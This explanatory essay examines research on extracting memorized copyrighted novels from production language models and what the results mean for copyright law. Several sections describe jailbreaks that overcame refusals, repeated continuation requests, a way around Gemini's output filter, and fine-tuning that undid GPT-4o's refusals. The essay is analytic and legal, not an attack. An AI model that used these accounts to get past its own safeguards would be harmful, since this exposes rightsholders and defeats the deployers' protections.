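A program that judges responses can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look worse, because it may make different mistakes on each. Suppose two models each give a forbidden answer half the time, and the program judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, it catches 90% of the forbidden answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%, and the two equally safe models appear to be 14 points apart.

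In the book study, false matches are rare because of the 100-word minimum, but the program could miss more genuine book text from one model than from another. For example, if a model departs from the book for more than 10 words after every 80 correct ones, the program counts none of its output. If the model does so only after every 800, the program counts all its correct words. The researchers did not measure how much text the program missed for each model.

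None of this weakens the finding that people can extract long books from production models. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that attempts to break safeguards can provide an "existence proof" without measuring anything, and one successful run is enough for such a proof.

### Three questions in one percentage

An nv-recall score combines how much of a book the model has memorized, how readily it outputs that text, and how hard the testers tried to extract it.

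The four models can't be ranked by how much they have memorized, because each score is only a minimum and a model with a lower score may have memorized more. The minimum is nearly all of four books for Claude, about 70% of the first Harry Potter novel for Gemini and Grok, and 3,182 words of that novel for GPT-4.1.

Ranking the models by how readily they complied gives almost the opposite order. When the researchers asked for the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini and Grok started to supply it, and Claude and GPT-4.1 did not. By that standard Claude moves from worst to joint best. Once the researchers got past the first refusal, Claude kept supplying text for hundreds of requests, while GPT-4.1 refused again. Gemini complied, but Google's filter initially withheld some of the text.

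Which of these models is "safest" depends on the user. Refusing a plain request protects against casual users, and a later refusal protects against people who get past the first. Neither is certain to stop someone who keeps retrying, as the chapter-by-chapter follow-up on GPT-4.1 showed.

The effort spent on each model is hard to compare. GPT-4.1 required the most attempts in Phase 1, but in the main runs the researchers stopped at its first refusal in Phase 2. They sent Claude the most requests to continue, and their most thorough published search for settings was for Gemini. They used no jailbreak on Grok and published no search for its settings, so its 70.3% may have taken the least effort of the four, which is a reason not to treat it as the most that could be extracted.

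### A study in which the order reverses

*RECAP*, the study from Carnegie Mellon and other institutions that gave GPT-4.1 feedback on its attempts, also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Grok. Duarte and colleagues used the same books and basic procedures for all three models, which makes their comparison fairer.

They first made a plain request that gave the model the start of a passage. Their full procedure added a summary of the passage, feedback on up to five rounds of attempts, and a jailbreak for refusals. The scores are ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1:

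| Model | Refused the plain request | Copyrighted books, plain request | Copyrighted books, full procedure | Public-domain books, plain request | Public-domain books, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 0.179 | 0.468 | 0.275 | 0.652 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2% | 0.027 | 0.212 | 0.042 | 0.255 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.2% | 0.008 | 0.624 | 0.051 | 0.819 |

(An appendix assigns the 0.468 to Claude and the 0.624 to GPT-4.1. The abstract gives 0.47 for GPT-4.1, so the appendix has probably swapped them.)

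On copyrighted books, GPT-4.1 scored highest and Claude lowest with the plain request, but Claude scored highest with the full procedure. The models' weights were the same both times, so the procedure changed the order.

GPT-4.1 leads on the plain request mostly because it answers. Any attempt at a continuation shares some words with the novel, whereas a refusal shares almost none. Even GPT-4.1 Nano, a much smaller model that memorized far less, scored 0.114 on copyrighted books by attempting continuations.

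The refusal rates in RECAP also conflict with the Stanford–Yale results. Gemini never refused in Phase 1 of the Stanford–Yale study but refused 85.2% of the plain requests in RECAP. GPT-4.1 took thousands of attempts on some books in the Stanford–Yale study but refused only 2.9% in RECAP. The two teams worded their requests differently and asked for different passages, so each refusal rate applies to the kind of request tested rather than to the model in general.

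Gemini's low final score is poor evidence of how much text it memorized. Duarte and colleagues found that their procedure overcame most of Gemini's refusals, yet its scores stayed low. They suggest that filters outside the model were blocking the text. In the Stanford–Yale study, after the researchers got around such a filter, Gemini produced the longest block in any of the published comparisons.

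The comparison between Claude and GPT-4.1 is more informative. With the full procedure, Claude scored higher on copyrighted books, public-domain books and a set of research papers (0.575 against 0.445). This suggests that more memorized text can be extracted from Claude under similar conditions, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 95.8% and 4.0%.

Even this measure reflects more than memorization, because it also depends on how well a model uses feedback. Claude continued to improve noticeably in the second round of feedback, while GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing after the first. GPT-4.1 also wrote the feedback for all the models, including itself. The published spread shows how much scores vary between books, not between repeated runs.

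RECAP also counted how many 40-token passages (about 30 words each) the models reproduced with at most five wrong tokens. For the first Harry Potter book, Claude produced about 3,000 and GPT-4.1 more than 2,000. The 3,182 words that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from GPT-4.1 would fill only about 100 such passages.

These counts don't reliably show what share of the book the models reproduced. Three thousand passages of 40 tokens make 120,000 tokens, slightly more than the whole novel probably contains, so some passages may overlap. The passages are also shorter than the usual 50-token minimum, and the models had summaries to work from.

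But Duarte and colleagues ran the whole procedure on five books published too recently to be in the training data, and got at most one passage per book from any model. They also had another model check the Harry Potter summaries and feedback for giveaways, and it flagged 6.2% of the summaries and 4.0% of the feedback as too detailed. Leaks on that scale could not account for thousands of passages. GPT-4.1 has evidently memorized much more of the novel than the 4.0% extracted in the Stanford–Yale study suggests.

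### Whether different companies' models memorize the same books

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026, concludes that models from different companies have memorized largely the same text. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training in expanding plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books not used in that extra training.

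For every pair of models, the coverage scores across the books had a correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. The matched words also came from largely the same places within each book. The overlap between two models' matched words was 90% to 97% as large as the overlap between two halves of a single model's responses, which is about the highest overlap that could be expected.

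Both results rest on the five-word coverage measure that Cooper considers invalid. One objection is that a model can assemble a short match from the summary without remembering the book, because the summaries contain names, events in order and some of the book's own phrases. This affects the agreement between models because all three worked from summaries of the same passages. If a summary gives away part of a passage, it can produce matches in the same place for all three.

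A check in the study indicates how large this effect could be. GPT-4o had coverage of 19.4% on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* after extra training only on synthetic stories, although its longest exact match was 18 words. The other two models had 20.3% and 28.2%. The study's highest figures, 85% to 90%, are far above that level, so memorization probably explains a good part of the agreement. Measuring how much would require running the procedure on books the models had never seen.

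Cooper also found in the study's released code that GPT-4o received an extra instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order. The other two models apparently did not, so coverage levels are hard to compare between models, even if the correlation holds.

The Stanford–Yale counts, which include only blocks of at least 100 words, also show that the most extractable books are largely the same across models, despite enormous differences in how much text each model produces. When the twelve books are ranked by nv-recall for each model, the rank correlation is 0.80 between Claude and Gemini, 0.82 between Claude and Grok, and 0.91 between Gemini and Grok. However, twelve hand-picked books are a small sample, and many of the scores near the bottom are only a few hundred words apart.

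This agreement weakens the idea that OpenAI's models memorize little. If GPT-4o was trained on largely the same books as its rivals and memorized the same parts, a low score for an OpenAI model is more likely to reflect its safeguards. The longer matches are better evidence than the coverage figures, and include a 200-word passage of Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah* that GPT-4o produced after extra training on her other books.

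But GPT-4o is an older model than GPT-4.1, and the extra training changed it further, so its results can't show what GPT-4.1's weights contain. RECAP is stronger evidence on that point because it tested GPT-4.1 itself. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that GPT-4.1 memorized only a chapter's worth of Harry Potter. They don't settle whether it memorized less than Claude, though RECAP's scores suggest that it did.

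### What a fair test would look like

Ahmed and colleagues say that a ranking would require a much larger study under more controlled conditions. Its designers would first have to choose one question to study. They could measure how much of a book someone can extract with a fixed amount of effort, but they can't directly observe a production model's memory.

To rank the models, researchers would need to put the same effort into testing each one. They would give every model the same plain request, then the same jailbreak with the same number of attempts, and score the two stages separately. They would try equally many settings on each model, using books excluded from the final result. They would also allow the same total length of output, retry refusals equally often, and resume a run after a server error instead of ending it.

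If each model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 28 points (20 × √2), far more than the 6.5 points between Gemini and Grok on Harry Potter. Averaging about 89 runs of each model (2 × 20² ÷ 3²) would reduce that standard deviation to 3 points. Confirming a large gap, like the one between Claude and Gemini on *Frankenstein*, would take far fewer runs.

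The Stanford–Yale selection favored heavily memorized books, but in a completely random sample, most books would probably score close to zero on every model. When Duarte and colleagues tried five obscure public-domain books on GPT-4.1, they recovered far fewer passages than from famous ones. (Each of the five had fewer than 500 downloads a month from Project Gutenberg, an online library, while *Frankenstein* had more than 250,000.) It would be better to sort books by popularity and draw a random sample from each group. Several books published too recently for any of the models to have trained on should also go through both phases as controls.

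Such a study would be expensive. Claude's twelve final runs cost an average of about $107, so ten runs on each of 50 books would cost more than $53,000 for Claude alone.

As an easier first step, the researchers could cut every Harry Potter output they already have to its first 4,000 words and score each one against the opening of the novel. This would compare the four models on the part of the book that GPT-4.1 reached before refusing, but it would not remove the differences in jailbreaks and settings.

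### Models released since

A search of research papers posted since February 2026 found no test of book extraction on a newer production model. The search did not cover news reports or the companies' own publications. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* appeared after the Stanford–Yale paper, but it tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

The 2025 scores are a poor guide to the models that have replaced these four. Results can differ greatly even within one product line. RECAP recovered more than 2,000 passages of the first Harry Potter book from GPT-4.1 and fewer than 100 from GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller model in the same series. A newer model may also differ in training data and safeguards, and any of these differences could raise or lower its score.

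## What the differences between the models mean for copyright

A model that reproduces a copyrighted novel raises two legal questions: whether its output infringes the copyright, and whether its stored weights are themselves a copy of the book. The four models look fairly similar on the first question but very different on the second.

### Whether the output infringes

An output can infringe a book's copyright without copying the book exactly or in full. US courts look for substantial similarity, and Lemley and Cooper consider near-verbatim text similar enough. A small part of the book is enough if it contains more than a trivial ("de minimis") amount of protected expression.

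The gap between Claude's nv-recall of 95.8% and GPT-4.1's 4.0% matters less for copyright than it seems to. GPT-4.1's 3,182 matched words include a block of 821, far more than a passing quotation. Text that scores zero could also infringe if it imitates a book closely enough, so nv-recall is not a legal measure. Claude's copies of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* do not infringe copyright in the United States, because both books are in the public domain there.

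It is harder to say who is responsible for an infringing output. Rudy Telscher, a partner at the law firm Husch Blackwell, told the Financial Times that reproducing an entire book without a jailbreak is "clearly a copyright violation". But he added that the companies' liability may depend on how often this happens.

No run in the study quite matches Telscher's example. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak but left out about a quarter or more of the novel, while Claude's nearly complete copy required one. These omissions probably wouldn't help Google or xAI much, since copying part of a book is enough to infringe copyright.

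Nobody knows how often ordinary users receive memorized text. Lemley and Cooper distinguish extraction, where someone deliberately tries to get memorized text out of a model, from regurgitation, where the model outputs it without anyone trying. The Stanford–Yale study tested only extraction, and Lemley and Cooper say researchers have rarely studied how common regurgitation is.

OpenAI has already drawn a similar distinction in court. The New York Times alleged that GPT-4 could reproduce dozens of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" that included sections of the articles, The Atlantic reports. "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way," the company wrote. A company could say the same about sending hundreds of requests for the next part of a novel. It would have more trouble arguing that the text came from the prompts,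 because Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the opening words.

### Whether the model is a copy

If the weights are a copy of a book, a company could infringe even if no user received a page of it. Every duplicate of the weights would be another copy of the book. Lemley and Cooper point out that this would be worse for companies that publish their weights than for those that keep them private, because each download makes a new duplicate. All four models in the study had private weights.

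Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *Times* has requested this for GPT models that incorporate its work. Deleting only the memorized text would be a milder remedy, but Lemley and Cooper say that completely removing information from an existing model is very difficult, and perhaps impossible.

In 2023, AI companies told the US Copyright Office that their models contain no copies of their training data. OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from." Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft made similar claims, according to The Atlantic.

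These statements are hard to reconcile with the study unless "copy" has a narrow meaning, such as a readable text file. Gemini produced 60,974 words of a novel from its opening, so its weights must hold the information needed to write them. Cerys Wyn Davies, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told the Financial Times that the findings could be a problem for anyone who argues that models don't store or reproduce copyrighted works.

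The Copyright Office has since taken a view much less favorable to the companies. In US law, a copy is a physical object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough that someone can perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. In a pre-publication report from 2025, the Office reasoned that weights are fixed, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no case in support.

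### What courts have decided

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted that the authors who sued had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

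In *Kadrey*, the judge cited expert testimony that Meta's Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. In *Bartz*, the judge acknowledged that Claude had memorized significant portions of books, but said the plaintiffs had not alleged that this was a problem. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle that case, after a ruling that storing pirated books was infringing. The settlement did not concern Claude's outputs.

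The Stanford–Yale study provides the kind of evidence those plaintiffs lacked, but for other authors' books. Its use is limited because memorization varies so much between books. A court could learn almost nothing from Claude's copy of Harry Potter about whether Claude could reproduce a less famous novel.

A German court has gone further than the American ones. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA's favor, finding that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and that both the outputs and the memorized text in the weights infringed copyright.

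Ease of extraction was central to the ruling. The models produced the lyrics in response to questions as simple as what a song's refrain was, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The firm also reports that the court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what the models displayed, according to MME (2026), another law firm.

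OpenAI's case is still under appeal, according to Lemley and Cooper's November 2026 article. After the ruling, the European Audiovisual Observatory noted that a Hungarian case then before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, was expected to clarify the questions of interpretation.

The Munich court reached a similar result on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an AI music company. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, adds that Suno must pay damages. The court again treated memorization in the model as copying.

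An English court had decided the opposite in 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The rulings conflict on the law, but Lemley and Cooper note that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence.

### Lemley and Cooper's test

No US court has decided whether a model is a copy of a book it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find that a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort.

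One argument for saying that a model contains a book depends on how much of the text a person must supply to get the rest out. Opening a file on a computer takes only its name. Producing *Hamlet* with Microsoft Word requires typing the whole play, so Word does not contain it. A model that continues a novel from its first sentence is much closer to the file than to Word.

They sort memorized books into three groups:

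- **Easy to extract.** Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short prompt, with the same result each time. A court would probably find a copy in the weights.
- **Not extractable by any known method.** Llama was trained on *Sandman Slim*, but the researchers could not get it to reproduce the novel. There is no copy in any meaningful legal sense.
- **Extractable only after hundreds or thousands of tries.** There is probably no copy, although the model has memorized the text.

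The last conclusion is the most debatable. Lemley and Cooper argue that if a prompt yields the book once in 1,000 tries, the other 999 outputs were not stored in the model beforehand, so it would be strange to say that the one infringing output was. But they also give a reason to doubt this: the memorized text might have a probability of 1 in 1,000, while each of the other outputs has a probability of only 1 in 100 million. The book would then be 100,000 times as likely as any other output, which makes it look much less like newly generated text.

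Cooper had earlier argued for a broader definition. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann, emphasizes that the Copyright Act covers objects from which a work "can be" reproduced. On that reading, even a small probability of reproducing the work would be enough, regardless of the effort required, provided the probability is too high to be a coincidence.

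Besides Anthropic, Lemley has represented Stability AI and Meta in cases the article discusses, but he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper, who helped lead the extraction study, used to work for Microsoft. Authors are suing Microsoft and OpenAI together. The test is only a tentative prediction of what courts will do, and Lemley and Cooper find it unsatisfying as policy. They would prefer a rule based only on whether a model outputs infringing text. Such a rule would generally be better for AI companies.

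### The test applied to the Harry Potter runs

Lemley and Cooper don't analyze the four production models separately. In a footnote to their discussion of Llama, they list the Stanford–Yale results, with and without jailbreaks, among extraction methods "that fit this general description". This suggests they don't think a jailbreak automatically rules out a copy.

Applied to the Harry Potter runs, the test gives roughly these answers:

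| Model | Getting the first response | Continuing | Published nv-recall | Does the model contain a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | One plain request | 52 requests | 70.3% | Probably, of most of the novel |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One plain request | At least 171 requests, after avoiding a filter | 76.8% | Probably, unless the filter counts |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jailbreak, best response on attempt 258 | 480 requests | 95.8% | Depends on whether refusals count |
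| GPT-4.1 | Jailbreak, best response on attempt 5,179 | 31 requests, then a refusal | 4.0% | Probably not of the whole novel |

Claude produced the most complete copy, but xAI and Google may have a weaker legal position than Anthropic because their models supplied the text when someone simply asked for it.

Grok is the clearest case because the researchers used no jailbreak and encountered no filter. They did send 52 requests to continue, but each one moved the text forward rather than retrying the same passage.

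Even so, the evidence is weaker than it is for Llama. Part of Lemley and Cooper's argument about Llama is that anyone can repeat the result. Ahmed and colleagues mostly report single runs, and Grok's output doesn't match its billing records. A court would probably want to see the run repeated, but outsiders can no longer repeat it.

Gemini's filter matters only if a court should test the product as customers use it, rather than the model alone. The filter is part of the system around the model and doesn't change what the weights contain.

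For Claude, the answer depends on what counts as a try. When Lemley and Cooper discuss works that take hundreds of tries, they mean that the model usually writes something else. The 258 attempts with Claude served mainly to get past a refusal, after which it reproduced more than nine-tenths of the novel in one run. The number of attempts therefore reflects the safeguard more than how well Claude had memorized the book.

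Counting attempts could also lead a court to find a copy of Orwell's *1984* in Claude's weights, because the best opening response came on attempt 6, but not a copy of Rowling's novel. That would be an odd result, since Claude's finished copies of the two books were about equally complete.

Lemley and Cooper suggest another way to take safeguards into account. A court could accept that the weights contain a copy but treat it as de minimis because users can't practically extract it. Courts have done something similar with artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film. No court has applied this idea to a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study finding that de minimis arguments usually fail. The defense would be weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave its best response within six attempts for half of the books.

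Under this test, a model could also go from containing no legal copy to containing one, with no change to its weights, because researchers found a new extraction method. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nobody had publicly shown how to extract a novel from it, but Ahmed and colleagues had done so by September. Lemley and Cooper accept that the result will depend on the state of extraction research.

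### A model that refuses to output memorized text

GPT-4.1 is the hardest case. The main run recovered only part of one chapter, but RECAP's results suggest that the weights contain far more of the novel than the model readily outputs.

Under Lemley and Cooper's test, OpenAI could avoid having an infringing copy by training the model to refuse reliably. Under the reading in *The Files are in the Computer*, refusals would make no difference if the model can still output the text at a rate above chance. Both articles say that memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it, but they differ on whether it should legally count as a copy.

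One reason to give a refusal more weight than a filter is that companies train refusals into the model, so anyone who copies the weights copies the refusals too. A filter is separate software that can be left behind. But more training can undo refusals, as *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* showed with GPT-4o.

The retrained model differs from the one the public uses, but OpenAI has let customers do this kind of training through its API. A court that cares about practical access would have to decide whether those customers' access counts.

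Even if a court found that a model contained a copy of a book, the company could still argue fair use. Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments for allowing training also apply to memorized text that stays inside the model. This defense would be easiest to make for GPT-4.1, which usually withheld the text, and harder for Gemini and Grok. The companies also sell access to the models, which would weaken the defense because the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision gave commercial use more weight against fair use.

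### Use of the study in court

A search through early December 2026 found no ruling or court filing that cites the Stanford–Yale study. The search covered only a small part of the record, since more than 100 lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending.

One of the most important cases is *In re OpenAI*, a group of lawsuits in New York brought by news organizations and book authors. Both sides were due on September 4, 2026 to ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing starts in OpenAI MDL Litigation before Judge Stein* (2026). The Authors Guild (2026) says its side's motion asks the court to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books and copying them for training. The US government has filed a brief supporting fair use, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs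 Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

The study has featured little in outside briefs so far. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed by an Emory University law professor in support of neither side, cites the earlier study of open-weight models but not this one, which tested production models. Sag argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". By that standard, the thousands of attempts on GPT-4.1 would count for little. Even the plain requests to Gemini and Grok might not qualify as realistic, because they asked for a book's exact text.

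The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group that supports the plaintiffs, lists neither study among its authorities. Its brief focuses on training, licensing markets and pirated sources. The production study would also be hard to use against OpenAI, because OpenAI's model had the lowest score on Harry Potter.

The results could be more useful against the other three companies. On December 22, 2025, two weeks before the study came out, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, including the makers of all four tested models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports that they accuse the companies of training on pirated books. For that claim, the writers wouldn't need to show that a model is a copy. Extracting long passages of their books from a model would help prove that its maker had trained on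 them.

A federal judge later ruled that the writers must pursue their claims in separate lawsuits, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. That makes the differences between models more important, because Claude's nearly complete copy of Harry Potter is not evidence of what xAI or Google did.
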